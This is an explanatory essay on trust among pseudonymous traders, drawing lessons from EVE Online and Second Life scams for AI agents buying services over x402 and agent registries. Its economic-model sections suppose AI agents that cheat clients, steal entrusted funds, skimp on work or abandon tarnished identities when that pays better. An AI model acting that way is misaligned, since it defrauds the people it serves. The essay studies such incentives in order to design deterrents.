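# Lessons from virtual-world economies for trust among autonomous AI agents

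## Trading with strangers in game worlds and among AI agents

Virtual worlds are online games and social spaces where thousands of people share one lasting setting, each through a character with an invented name. In some, players make goods, sell, lend and invest, using a currency that exists only on the operator's servers. Two of the best-documented of these economies are in EVE Online, a space game from the Icelandic company CCP Games, and Second Life, a social world from Linden Lab of San Francisco. Both opened in 2003, and their users have since had to decide whether to hand money to people they know only by screen name.

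Computer programs now face the same decision. An *AI agent* is a program built on an AI model that takes actions, such as choosing and paying for a service, with little or no human approval of each step. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, who could be held responsible for what it does. Since 2025, agents have been buying data and computing services in open markets, usually for a few cents or less, from sellers they know very little about.

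### Paying first

Suppose an agent valuing a company needs the latest count of its shares, and a seller it has never dealt with offers a data sheet for eight cents. The agent must pay before it sees the sheet, and the payment is final. Even after reading the sheet, the agent cannot easily tell whether the figure is correct, stale or invented, because it does not already know the right number. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested AI agents on similar purchases, some for a tenth of a cent, from simulated sellers that sometimes charged twice for the same sheet or delivered the wrong thing. They point out that an agent can pay exactly the agreed price and still end up using figures from the wrong market.

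Part of the problem is *hidden quality*, which economists call *adverse selection*. Buyers cannot tell good sellers from bad ones, so the bad drive out the good. Suppose an accurate sheet costs six cents to compile and is worth ten to the buyer, while an invented one costs nothing and is worth nothing. A buyer who thinks half the sellers are honest will pay at most five cents, which doesn't cover an honest seller's costs. The honest sellers leave, and the buyer is then right to offer nothing, even though trading an accurate sheet for eight cents would have left both sides better off.

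The other part is *hidden action*, or *moral hazard*. The seller is able to do the work but chooses how much care to take after being paid, when the buyer cannot watch. Sending last year's sheet saves the six cents. Testing a seller beforehand helps with hidden quality but does little about hidden action, since a seller who passes the test can still do careless work on the next order. The prospect of losing something later is what restrains that seller.

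### Records, names and deposits

A *reputation system* is a record of past conduct, usually ratings, that strangers consult before they trade. It can help with both problems by helping buyers tell good sellers from bad ones and by giving sellers a reputation to lose. The record has to be attached to an identity, which online is usually a *pseudonym*, a lasting name or account that is not publicly tied to a legal person. The owner of a pseudonym can build up goodwill for years without anyone learning who they are.

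A trader with a bad record can also quickly drop that identity and start again under a new one, which is called *whitewashing*. In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many identities to fake endorsements or gain influence. A crude and very common example in EVE Online is the "ISK doubling" offer, in which a player in a busy trading system promises to return twice whatever anyone sends. The satisfied customers who vouch for the offer are often the scammer's own extra characters, according to the newcomers' guide kept by EVE University, a teaching organisation run by players.

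Some doublers do pay out on small sums. This is a small-scale *exit scam*, in which a trader deals honestly until others have entrusted them with enough, then takes it and leaves. A *Ponzi scheme*, an investment fraud that pays earlier investors out of later investors' deposits, is related. Both cause problems for reputation systems because the good record is genuine, since early customers did get their money.

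Traders can also put money or goods at risk in advance. With *escrow*, a third party or a program holds them until both sides have done their part. A *stake* is money that a trader deposits and forfeits if found to have cheated. A *warrant* is a stake attached to one specific claim, and the buyer collects it if the claim proves false. The seller of the data sheet, for example, might put up fifty cents on the claim that its share count matches the company's latest filing. Losing a deposit hurts even a trader who never plans to come back, while a bad rating does not. But deposits don't settle who decides whether the share count was wrong.

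### EVE Online

Nearly all of EVE's players share one world run by CCP (those in China have a separate one), whereas many online games split their players among parallel copies. Everyone trades in the same markets, and each character keeps the same name everywhere. Players mine ore from asteroids, manufacture ships, haul cargo and rob one another. The game had more than 200,000 players in 2007, when CCP hired an economist, Eyjólfur Guðmundsson. He described the company's approach as laissez-faire in Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?*. Players form corporations, which own ships and money jointly and whose leaders decide which members may use them. Corporations join together in alliances. Nobody outside the game enforces the promises that all this depends on.

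The operator declines to do so as a matter of policy. CCP Games states in *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* that its rules permit scamming, confidence tricks and theft. In Kotaku's *Eve Online Scams Aren’t Just Legal, They’re Encouraged*, Lee Yancy quotes a support note about players who fall for a scam: "there is nothing the Support Team can do for the victim."

CCP does ban some scams, including frauds that use charity as a front, any scam in the star systems where new players begin, and posing as CCP or faking one of its official services. It reimburses players whom a seller has deceived about a character in the Character Bazaar, the official market for buying and selling characters. In its *Notice concerning scams citing the wallet API*, CCP also banned doubling scams that rely on forged transaction records, complaining that victims kept contacting customer support because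 they thought the software was broken. Most of these rules protect newcomers or confidence in the company and its systems. CCP leaves established players to decide whether to trust each other, and most of the investment frauds and insider thefts EVE is known for broke no rule of the game.

Players can easily get extra identities. One account holds three characters, a player may open several accounts, and CCP has offered a limited version of the game for free since 2016. CCP can see which characters share an account, but other players generally cannot. Players can also trade characters through the Character Bazaar, so a name with a clean history may have a new owner.

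The game's currency is *ISK*, short for interstellar kredits. Officially it has value only inside EVE, and the rules forbid selling it for real money. But players can use dollars to buy game time from CCP as an item called PLEX, then sell it to other players for ISK, which gives ISK a dollar price. Yancy, for instance, valued a large warship at about 30 billion ISK, or roughly $500, a rate of 60 million ISK to the dollar. The rate changes over time and measures what an honest player would have to spend to acquire the ISK. A thief can't legitimately sell stolen ISK for cash, so dollar figures for losses in EVE are best read as replacement costs.

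### Second Life

Second Life has no set missions. Its users build the virtual world themselves, sell one another the clothes, buildings and small programs they make, and rent out virtual land. They pay in *Linden dollars* (L$), which they can exchange for US dollars on the LindeX, a market that Linden Lab runs. Scientific American reported that in 2007 the company's finance chief was managing the currency's supply to hold the exchange rate steady.

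Its lawyers were more cautious, describing the currency as a limited licence that users could not redeem with Linden Lab. A writer for MIT Technology Review (2007) compared the two positions and concluded that Linden dollars were real money for as long as the company allowed them to be. The practical difference from EVE is large for a dishonest trader, who can sell Linden dollars to another user for US dollars through an official channel.

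In its early years, Linden Lab stayed out of disputes over trades between Second Life residents. Its *Terms of Service Archive/Through 5 October 2010* (2010), which took effect after Second Life's best-known bank failures, kept much of that stance. Users in good standing could open additional accounts, and the company did not guarantee identity information about anyone. Users dealt with one another "entirely at your own risk". To enter, they had to release Linden Lab from all claims arising from disputes with other users.

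By then, though, the company had expanded its role. The same terms banned running a virtual "bank" and let Linden Lab halt or reverse currency exchanges where it suspected fraud. Linden Lab could also close a user's account, along with any others it judged to be related. An expelled user forfeited the Linden dollars in the account and had no right to return under another name. So pseudonyms in Second Life hid traders from each other much better than from the operator, and the operator could impose penalties that residents could not.

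### How AI agents buy from one another

Much of the open trade between agents runs over *x402*, a protocol that lets software pay for a web service within the request itself, usually in digital dollars. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved but hardly anyone used. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed the protocol and has since handed it to an independent body with 40 member organisations, including Visa, Mastercard and Google. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts that body, says the standard can carry card payments as well as digital currency.

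An agent that needs a share count can look for a seller in the searchable catalogue described in Coinbase's *x402 Bazaar (Discovery Layer)*. A service enters the catalogue when Coinbase's system first settles a payment for it, with no separate registration. Search results depend on how well a listing fits the query and on a quality score, which takes into account the number of distinct buyers and payments over the past 30 days, how recently anyone used the service, and how complete its description is. None of these measures whether the data is right, and Coinbase advises buyers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement".

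The purchase takes four steps, which Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sets out for developers:

1. The agent requests the resource.
2. The seller's server answers with code 402 and the terms: how much to pay, in what form and to whom.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached.
4. The server verifies the payment and returns the resource with a receipt.

Neither side needs an account with the other. A go-between called a *facilitator* usually checks the payment, submits it to a blockchain (a public ledger that no single party controls), and covers the network's fee. Settlement takes about a second and, under the protocol's two main payment schemes, is irreversible. Unlike card customers, buyers have no chargebacks and get a refund only if the seller chooses to send one. Coinbase acknowledges that this protects sellers and leaves buyers to choose carefully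 whom to pay. It recommends spending limits, which cap a buyer's losses but don't help identify bad sellers.

An agent can check on a counterparty through *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard for public blockchain registries of AI agents' identities, ratings and validations. The identity registry gives each agent a number that leads to a file with its name, its network addresses and, if the owner wishes, its payment wallet. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients, and a lookup returns the number of ratings and a summary score. The validation registry stores the verdicts of independent checkers, who might, for example, run a job again with their own money at stake. The standard does not cover payment, although a reviewer can attach proof of an x402 payment to a rating. x402 does not require buyers to look anyone up before paying.

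The standard's drafters warned that Sybil attacks could still inflate the reputation of fake agents, and that a registry entry cannot guarantee that an agent does what its owner advertises. An entry is also a transferable token, so a buyer can acquire an identity along with its ratings, much as in EVE's character market. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that fewer than three in ten entries on Ethereum and on Base, two of the main blockchains involved, had a valid registration file in May 2026.

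By August 2026 the registries held 386,665 identities across 26 networks, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, from 16,892 buyer addresses to 84,314 seller addresses. The payments totaled about $639,000, an average of five and a half cents each.

Much of this traffic may not be trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They classed 21% as fictitious because the money returned to the same wallet or moved round a closed loop. Another 64% moved between wallets in a single linked cluster. Some of these may be legitimate, since a company that funds all its customers' agents from one account leaves the same trace. But because facilitators pay the network fees, anyone can generate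 millions of payments at almost no cost. Of the $44 million that changed hands, Ling and colleagues could follow only about $188,000 to a service they could name. The totals are therefore not a reliable measure of how many strangers trust one another with money, which also casts some doubt on catalogues that rank sellers by their number of buyers and payments.

### Sealed and open agent economies

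The harm a dishonest agent can do depends partly on how closely its market is connected to the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether someone designed the economy deliberately or it emerged as people put agents to work. Permeability is how far events inside the economy can affect the human economy outside, and the reverse. A crash or fraud in an impermeable economy stays inside it, which makes such an economy suitable for experiments, whereas fraud in a permeable one can harm people outside.

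Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think an agent economy completely sealed off from the human one would be useless, because agents are useful for dealing with people and existing businesses. They expect that without deliberate effort, a large agent economy will emerge that nobody designed and that is open to the human one. They think this is hard to stop because how open the economy is depends on everyone's choices together, and no single actor controls it. As a partial barrier, they suggest giving agents their own currency, with supervised exchange into ordinary money.

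For years, EVE Online has had something close to a barrier between its economy and real money. Players can bring dollars in by buying game time, but the rules allow no official way to take them out. Second Life lets money move in both directions. The x402 market has hardly any barrier, since an agent that loses digital dollars is losing its principal's real money.

Game worlds are a useful comparison for agent markets because traders in both face similar problems. They deal with pseudonyms, such as a character's name, a wallet address or a number in a registry. A trader with a bad reputation can get a new name for little or nothing, so a blank record may belong to an honest beginner or a known thief. Traders who are cheated also have little legal recourse. EVE's operator permits fraud in the game, Second Life's made its users sign away their claims against it, and an agent cheated of eight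 cents by an unknown wallet on another continent has lost far less than a lawyer's letter would cost. One limit of the comparison, which the economist Tyler Cowen raised with Scientific American in 2007, is that most people in virtual worlds are playing for fun. But the players' money was often real, and they had to find ways of trading without knowing whom they were dealing with.

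## The theory of when reputation keeps traders honest

A trader whom no court can reach may still keep promises if keeping them is more profitable than breaking them. Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when this is the case in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They assumed that no government or other third party enforces contracts, so customers can punish a firm only by no longer buying from it. They also assumed that all customers learn when a firm cheats one of them, so the firm loses them all in the next period.

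Even then, a firm may cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because an honest firm earns nothing extra and so loses nothing when its customers leave. For the firm to stay honest, customers have to pay more than cost, and the extra income it expects over the years has to be worth more than it could gain by cheating once. Klein and Leffler compare this price premium to "protection money".

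Their model assumes that a firm caught cheating cannot start again in the same industry under a new name, but online it usually can, so the condition for honesty needs another term. Honesty pays when the present value of the income from a good reputation exceeds the gain from one theft plus the present value of starting again under a new name.

### What a good name is worth

Suppose clients entrust a trader with $1,000, on which she earns $50 a month in fees. She values a dollar received a month from now at 98 cents today, a *discount factor* of 0.98. Her fees, counting this month's, are then worth 50 / (1 − 0.98) = $2,500. If stealing the $1,000 meant she could never trade again, it would leave her $1,500 worse off.

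Now suppose she can return under a new name and get back to $50 a month after *n* months. Stealing is then worth 1,000 + 2,500 × 0.98ⁿ, which is more than $2,500 if *n* is below about 25. So even two years without income would not deter her. A forfeitable stake can make up the difference:

| Months until income resumes | Value of stealing now | Stake needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,450 | $950 |
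| 12 | $2,962 | $462 |
| 24 | $2,539 | $39 |
| 36 | $2,208 | none |
| Never | $1,000 | none |

These stakes ignore the cost of locking up money, which raises them somewhat.

The temptation to steal increases when the funds entrusted to her grow faster than her fees. Each extra dollar of funds adds a dollar to what she can steal, but it adds a dollar to the value of her reputation only if it brings in two cents a month in fees. Suppose her clients' funds reach $3,000 while her fees rise to just $75 a month. Her reputation is then worth $3,750, and she would have to face nearly 80 months without income to be deterred. At $10,000 in funds and $100 a month in fees, her reputation is worth $5,000, so she does better by stealing the funds even if she never works again, as in an exit scam.

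Expected growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler note that a firm needs a smaller premium if customers expect its sales to keep rising, because it has more future income to lose. Cheating is therefore a greater risk when a trader already holds a lot of money and expects little growth.

Shapiro (1983) pointed out in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* that the premium also has to repay sellers for the cost of building a reputation. In a 1980 working paper, Shapiro derived the price that both keeps sellers honest and repays this cost. The price is *c* + *r*(*c* − *c₀*), where *c* is the cost of good quality, *c₀* is the cost of the worst quality anyone can sell, and *r* is the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover the quality of what they bought.

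The data sheet from the previous section costs six cents to compile accurately and nothing to invent. If a seller supplies one sheet a month, buyers discover a fake within a month, and interest is 2% a month, a price of 6.12 cents is enough to keep the seller honest. But a new seller has no record, so buyers pay nothing for the first sheet, and an honest seller loses six cents on it. The later premium of 0.12 cents a month over cost is a 2% return on that loss. If buyers take a year to discover fakes, the price has to rise to about 7.6 cents, and newcomers work unpaid for longer. Agents that buy every few seconds could in principle keep sellers honest with tiny premiums, but only if they quickly find out when a figure is wrong.

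### Why newcomers have to pay

Shapiro had to assume that newcomers sell at a loss, because otherwise anyone could sell rubbish for one period, leave and come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, 2001) proved that some burden of this kind on newcomers is unavoidable when new names are free.

In their model, a large population meets in random pairs each period to play a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each period, some players leave and the same number arrive. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

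If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule last time. If players can change names freely, one can defect, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after anyone's first defection. That threat works in theory, but in practice one typing error would end cooperation for good, and Friedman and Resnick expect that someone would bring the system down for fun.

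A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When a veteran with a clean record meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran often defects. Veterans then have a reason to keep their names, because they would be treated as newcomers under new ones. If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time, according to the paper's formula.

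Compared with mutual cooperation, the veteran gains 1 point from each such encounter and the newcomer loses 2, although most of these newcomers have done nothing wrong. If a share *α* of players leaves each period, the population loses *α* / (2 − *α*) of what full cooperation would yield, or about 5% when *α* is a tenth. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

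Dues take many forms. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and among people trading cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first. In the model, letting veterans take advantage of newcomers is more efficient than starting newcomers on small trades, though small trades seem kinder. Dues benefit the veteran, while the value a newcomer gives up in a small trade goes to nobody.

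An entry fee would make the dues explicit, and it wastes nothing if the money goes to someone else. But people differ in what they can afford, so a fee large enough to stop a rich player from cheating and paying again may keep poor players out. A bond that only cheaters forfeit would be fairer, but some authority has to decide who cheated, and Friedman and Resnick thought internet users would often distrust such an authority.

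Their preferred remedy is a free identifier that its owner cannot replace. An intermediary issues each person at most one of these "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers per arena, such as a single auction site. The intermediary need not know which identifier belongs to whom, because a technique called a *blind signature* lets it certify an identifier without seeing it. This is like signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto the letter.

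If an intermediary issues each person a single permanent identifier, players can distrust anyone who uses an ordinary name, since an honest person has no reason to avoid using a permanent one. They can treat newcomers with permanent identifiers fairly, and full cooperation is possible again. But the intermediary has to verify each applicant's identity once, and a cheat who can borrow other people's identities can still collect several identifiers. An identifier that covers more activities makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also links activities that people may want to keep apart.

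### A model of AI agents that can start over

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) combines these ideas in a model of an AI agent that can abandon its identity. In the model, the agent's reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The *level* is how good its ratings are, and the *maturity* is how much evidence supports them. Together they determine how much business clients entrust to the agent.

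In the numerical examples, an agent's volume of business is the square root of the product of its level and maturity. An agent with perfect ratings gets 20% of the maximum business at a maturity of 0.04 and 80% at a maturity of 0.64. After each period of honest work, the agent's new level is a weighted average of its old level and the latest feedback, which depends on the quality of its service. Maturity changes in a similar way with the amount of recent activity.

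Each period the agent chooses between honest work and cheating. Honest work earns a fee *f* on each dollar of volume *v*, less the cost of providing quality and of keeping a stake locked up. An agent that cheats takes a share *θ* of the volume but forfeits a stake of *κ* per dollar. It also pays a fixed cost *K* to get back into business and, in the main version, restarts with almost no reputation. Looking only at the current period, cheating certainly brings in more than honest work when

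[*θ* − *f* − *κ*(1 − *a*)] × *v* > *K*

where *a* is the cost per period of locking up a dollar of stake. The condition leaves out what the agent saves by skimping on quality, which would make cheating more attractive still. To rule it out at every level of reputation, the stake *κ* has to exceed (*θ* − *f* − *K*/*v*max) / (1 − *a*), where *v*max is the largest possible volume. In their baseline example, a cheat can take 70% of the volume, the fee is 6%, *K* is 0.05 and the maximum volume is 1. If locking up a dollar costs three cents per period, the threshold is about 61% of the money the agent handles.

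Agents with future earnings to lose usually need a smaller stake. Gatta and colleagues define *temptation* as the lifetime value of cheating now minus the lifetime value of staying honest this period. A better reputation raises both values, because it attracts future fees and gives the agent access to more money it could steal. When reputations change slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if *θ*(1 − *β*) is greater than *f*, where *β* is the discount factor. For the trader with $1,000, who can steal everything and has a discount factor of 0.98, the threshold is again two cents per dollar. In a market where fees are below the threshold, a buyer who picks the best-rated agent picks the one with the most to gain from cheating.

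Gatta and colleagues also solved the model numerically over a grid of reputation levels and maturities. When stakes were larger or agents were more patient, cheating was generally the better choice over a narrower range of reputations. In one example, where reputations changed slowly and the discount factor was 0.9, agents with little business stayed honest while those with a lot cheated. Once the stake was large enough, honesty became the better choice for all of them.

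Under the formula for very slow-moving reputations, with the numbers from that example and no stake, cheating is profitable once an agent handles more than about 45% of the maximum volume. A stake of about 8% is enough to deter every agent, compared with the 61% needed when only the current period counts.

The 8% depends heavily on the re-entry cost *K*, which in this example is five times the total business that clients entrust to a new agent. If *K* is zero, the required stake is about 21% for the most established agent and 66% for a brand-new one, whose reputation grows too slowly to be worth protecting. Zero is probably too low, because *K* is meant to include the trouble of rebuilding a business as well as the price of a new name. Gatta and colleagues chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from a real market, so none of the percentages is a recommendation for real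 markets.

The formula also becomes less reliable when ratings respond quickly to new feedback. As Gatta and colleagues sped up the updating, the formula's predictions moved further from the full solution, and temptation no longer always rose with reputation.

In one result, cheating was generally attractive in fewer situations when it forced the agent to restart from nothing than when the agent could keep its old name with a worse rating, because a damaged name still has its long track record. This seems to go against the usual worry about whitewashing, but in an open market a cheat can choose whichever option is better for it. If a rating system lets hundreds of old good reviews outweigh one recent fraud, the cheat can easily keep trading under its old name.

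### What stakes cost, and when they fail

Stakes cost honest traders money too. Suppose locking up money costs the trader with $1,000 of client funds 1% a month, and she would need the same stake under a new name. If she could recover in a year, the stake needed to deter her rises from $462 to about $517, because holding it takes about $5 of her $50 monthly income and so makes her good name less valuable.

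Gatta and colleagues found that a larger stake can make cheating more tempting for an agent with a lot of business. This can happen when locking up a dollar costs more per period than 1 − *β*, because the cost of the stake reduces the income from honest work. In the slow-moving version, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat, but that result assumes that fees always exceed the cost of the stake. They did not analyse the case where fees fall below that cost, but suggest that very large stakes could backfire there.

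The model also predicts that, if agents always stay honest, a larger stake will reduce the effort they put into their work or leave it unchanged. Good work attracts more business, but with a larger stake, each extra dollar of business ties up more money and so earns less. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise using the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They suggest paying interest on the stake, or letting agents stake assets that have few other uses.

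Stakes may be less reliable in practice than in the model, because in the model an agent that cheats is always caught, loses its stake and ends up with a worse reputation. The model also replaces individual ratings with their average effect, so there are no unlucky bad reviews, and it leaves out fake endorsements.

Deterring theft takes a much larger stake when the thief might not be caught. If the trader with $1,000 had an even chance of getting away with the theft and keeping her name, the stake needed to deter her would rise from $462 to about $1,412, more than the money it protects. People whose deposits disappear will notice, but the buyer of a wrong share count may never find out. Stakes therefore work better against outright theft than against careless or invented work.

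### When everyone knows the end date

All of this depends on the trader having future business to lose. Suppose everyone knows that the market will close on a certain date. With 25 months left, the trader's remaining fees are worth about $991, so she would rather take the $1,000 even if she could never return.

Her clients can work this out, so they will not entrust her with anything from that point on. That leaves her with only one month's fees ahead of her when 26 months remain, so she steals then instead. Clients foresee that too, and the same reasoning applies to the 27th month from the end and so on back to the first day, so nobody trusts her even at the start. Klein and Leffler make this argument about firms and add that no premium is large enough to prevent it, because a firm has no future sales to lose in the last period.

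The argument requires both sides to know the end date. If clients know only that the business will end someday, a premium can still keep it honest for most of its life, though it will cheat some clients at the end. The risk of closure still weakens the incentive to be honest. If the market has a 5% chance of shutting down each month, the trader's effective discount factor falls from 0.98 to 0.931, and her reputation is worth only about $725, less than she could steal.

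A trader who privately plans to quit is harder to deal with because clients get no warning. Friedman and Resnick avoided this problem by assuming that players never know when they will leave. They note that a player who can sell a good reputation when leaving has a reason to maintain it.

Doubt about a trader's character can also prevent the unravelling. If clients think a trader might be honest by nature, even a purely selfish trader has a reason to act honestly in the early rounds, because cheating would reveal that she is selfish. Economists showed in 1982 that this kind of doubt can sustain cooperation in games with a fixed end.

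### Why reputations fade

That doubt may not last. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived player who deals with a series of one-time partners. The player is either committed to one way of behaving or free to do whatever benefits it most. Partners never see what the player does, only a public signal that is sometimes wrong, such as whether a job turned out well.

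Game theorists have proved that a player who is not truly committed cannot maintain a reputation for commitment indefinitely, unless the committed behaviour would be in the player's interest even in a single encounter. The player's partners eventually learn what kind of player they face.

The reason is that a single lapse does little damage to a strong reputation. Suppose a careful data seller delivers a bad sheet 2% of the time and a careless one 10% of the time. If buyers are 99.9% sure that a seller is careful, one bad sheet lowers their confidence only to about 99.5%. A selfish seller can therefore cut corners now and then with almost no effect on its reputation. Over thousands of sheets, though, the excess of bad ones builds up until buyers can tell from the record that the seller is cutting corners.

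Cripps and colleagues explain that perfect monitoring prevents this because a single lapse would expose the player at once, and partners could then withdraw their trust. When signals are noisy, partners cannot tell a lapse from bad luck.

The theorem is about the long run and does not specify how many trades it takes for a reputation to fade. Earlier researchers had found that a patient player can profit from a reputation even when monitoring is imperfect, and Cripps and colleagues do not dispute this. Some cooperation can also continue after partners know that a player is selfish, because the prospect of losing business can still lead the player to cooperate some of the time.

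Theoretical work suggests that lasting reputations need a continuing source of uncertainty, such as a chance that a seller's type changes over time. Buyers then have a reason to keep watching, and recent results continue to affect their judgment. AI agents may well meet this condition, since an owner can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. A registry that averages an agent's ratings over its whole life would hide such a change, because a week of bad ratings barely moves an average built up over years.

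## Investment frauds and insider thefts in EVE Online

An EVE Online player who invests ISK in another player's business has to trust the organiser to pay dividends or interest, because the game does not enforce these payments. Players have nevertheless sold one another shares and bonds since at least 2004, and some have opened banks. Several of the largest ventures ended in theft. Since CCP permits fraud, the thieves could explain their methods afterwards without risking punishment.

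### Real payouts and real references

The player James 315 wrote an unusually detailed confession, *Currin Trading* (2006), about a Ponzi scheme he ran that spring. He promised investors their money back after two weeks with 15–20% interest. Experienced players distrust new characters, so he spent two months building a history for his. He made a website for a secretive trading company, with backdated announcements that made it look about a year old. A public spreadsheet listed investments under code names, including dozens that James had made up. Investors knew only their own code names, so the first real customers could not tell that the other entries were fake.

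James recruited by private message, out of sight of the sceptics on EVE's forums. By his estimate, about one in twenty of the people he contacted sent money, usually a trial sum of 1 million to 50 million ISK. He paid all but one of them the full 20% return. One investor sent 10 million ISK, got 12 million back and then sent 100 million. A small trial can expose a cheat who never pays anyone, but James passed this one by paying a return of 2 million ISK and then received 50 times that amount.

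Another investor sent a billion ISK before asking how he could trust the company. James replied that there was no way to verify it and that people should invest only what they felt comfortable with. The investor sent another billion a few days later. People who made specific requests, such as referrals from several established players, never invested.

By late May the scheme had stalled at fifty-odd investors, so James announced a lottery with a prize of 1 billion ISK. Anyone could enter for free by posting in a public forum thread that they had invested with him. The replies ran to several pages and buried the sceptics' posts. James picked the winner himself, choosing a member of a large corporation who was likely to reinvest the prize and tell colleagues. After taking three months to reach 10 billion ISK, the scheme grew to 29 billion in another two weeks. It ended at just over 30 billion,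 worth several thousand dollars by his estimate, when CCP banned him by mistake. CCP later lifted the ban, and he kept the money.

Most of this comes from a man who boasts of lying, although Softpedia's *Eve Online Economy Suffers 700 billion ISK Scam* mentions a 30 billion ISK fraud by a player who fits his description. If his account is accurate, checking that the investors existed would have exposed the spreadsheet but not the forum thread, because the people posting there were real and the company had paid many of them.

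### The EVE Intergalactic Bank

James ended his memoir by accusing someone else of a much bigger fraud. A character called Cally had opened the EVE Intergalactic Bank in March 2006, promising to lend depositors' ISK to worthwhile projects. The bank offered a few percent a month. The Laboratorium's *When Virtual Banks Fail* points out that this was low for EVE, which suggested low risk. Cally dated from 2003, the game's first year, and the bank appeared to employ several tellers.

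According to James 315, the tellers were all Cally's own characters. They made the same spelling mistakes, and in early June they all disappeared at once while Cally was on a business trip. James also found it suspicious that deposits of a billion ISK or more earned interest only if they stayed for three months. This is weaker evidence, since ordinary banks also set special terms for large deposits. Depositors had seen the tellers disappear but mostly left their money in the bank.

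In August 2006, the bank's owner announced on EVE's forum that he had emptied it. Softpedia reported that he took about 700 billion ISK and another 100 billion in assets, while Ten Ton Hammer gave a total of 790 billion. CCP could not confirm the amount (Husemann, 2006, *EVE Online Press conference notes*). Softpedia valued the cash at over $100,000, but the prices it used give about $82,000.

The owner wrote that nobody who supported or worked for the bank had known his plans. But he also joked that he was a space Robin Hood with a "merry band of alts", meaning his extra characters, so it is unclear how many of the tellers were real people. Players who had vouched for the bank came under suspicion, and some pointed out that their endorsements had been lukewarm. They could truthfully say that the bank paid interest, but they could not know what its owner intended, and they lost only some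 credibility when they were wrong.

### Phaser Inc. and the arithmetic of 5% a week

Phaser Inc. promised much more and still attracted thousands of investors. Its founders, Eddie Lampert and Mordor Exuel, offered at least 5% a week and paid it for eight months. Like James, they avoided the market forums, according to Engadget's *EVE Evolved*. Investors' main protection was the right to withdraw, and the founders say they met more than 800 withdrawal requests. Each withdrawal also gave other investors evidence that the company could pay.

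On 12 August 2011 the founders closed all the accounts and kept the money that was left. In EVE Online's *Ponzi Scheme a Success*, a report on the game's official news site, Exuel said the operation had been a Ponzi scheme from the start. In their closing letter, quoted in a MetaFilter discussion titled *We don't have to worry about ISK for a very long time* (2011), the founders insisted that the testimonials "were all genuine".

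Kotaku Australia reports 345 billion ISK paid out, 453 billion withdrawn and 1.034 trillion kept, worth about $51,700. These sums add up to the 1.8 trillion ISK the founders said they had collected, of which they kept about 56%. One player refused to believe the total without proof.

Sources disagree about how many people invested. EVE Online's report counts 3,360 active accounts at closure, Engadget says 4,000 players, and Guinness World Records' *Most successful Ponzi scheme in EVE Online* says more than 8,000. The lowest figure covers only accounts that were still open, so people who had already withdrawn may explain part of the gap.

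A deposit that compounds at 5% a week grows to 1.05⁵² ≈ 12.6 times its original size in a year, a gain of about 1,164%. Phaser advertised a gain of 1,437%, which requires about 5.4% a week. No business earned this money for Phaser, so it had to pay the interest out of deposits.

Suppose 300 new investors join a Ponzi scheme every week, and each deposits 100 million ISK and collects 5 million a week in interest. Ten Ton Hammer's *EVE Online Ponzi Scheme Claims Over 1 Trillion ISK from Players* (2011) reported slightly more new investors per week for Phaser. New deposits bring in 30 billion ISK a week. After 20 weeks there are 6,000 investors, and their interest uses up all of the new money. The scheme holds a little over 300 billion ISK by then, about half of what it owes. Its balance then shrinks, and it runs out of money around week 41.

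Recruiting faster only postpones the scheme's shortage of money. To keep covering interest with new deposits of the same size, the scheme needs 5% more investors every week. Starting from 3,360 accounts, it would need about 42,000 after one year and 537,000 after two. Engadget reported that Phaser's 4,000 victims were more than 1% of EVE's players, which implies that the game had fewer than 400,000. Investors who reinvest their interest delay the shortage, but the scheme owes them more when they withdraw.

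The founders gain most by leaving when the balance is near its peak, and Phaser advertised heavily just before it closed. One commenter in the MetaFilter discussion had read that many investors recognised the scheme as a pyramid and hoped to get out early. Such investors care only whether the next few payments will arrive, so a record of prompt payment attracts them even if they don't believe in the business.

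### Ebank's directors and auditor

Ebank was a more serious attempt at a bank. It had a board of directors and an auditor, and several directors held parts of its reserves so that no one could take everything. By June 2009 players had deposited 2.3 trillion ISK. Engadget's *EVE Online's largest player-run bank rocked by embezzlement* (2009) reported that Ebank's chief executive, Ricdic, then took about 200 billion ISK, or 8.6% of deposits. According to The Independent's *Gamer steals from virtual world to pay real debts*, he sold the ISK to other players for A$6,300, about US$5,100. CCP banned him for the sale, but the theft itself was within the rules.

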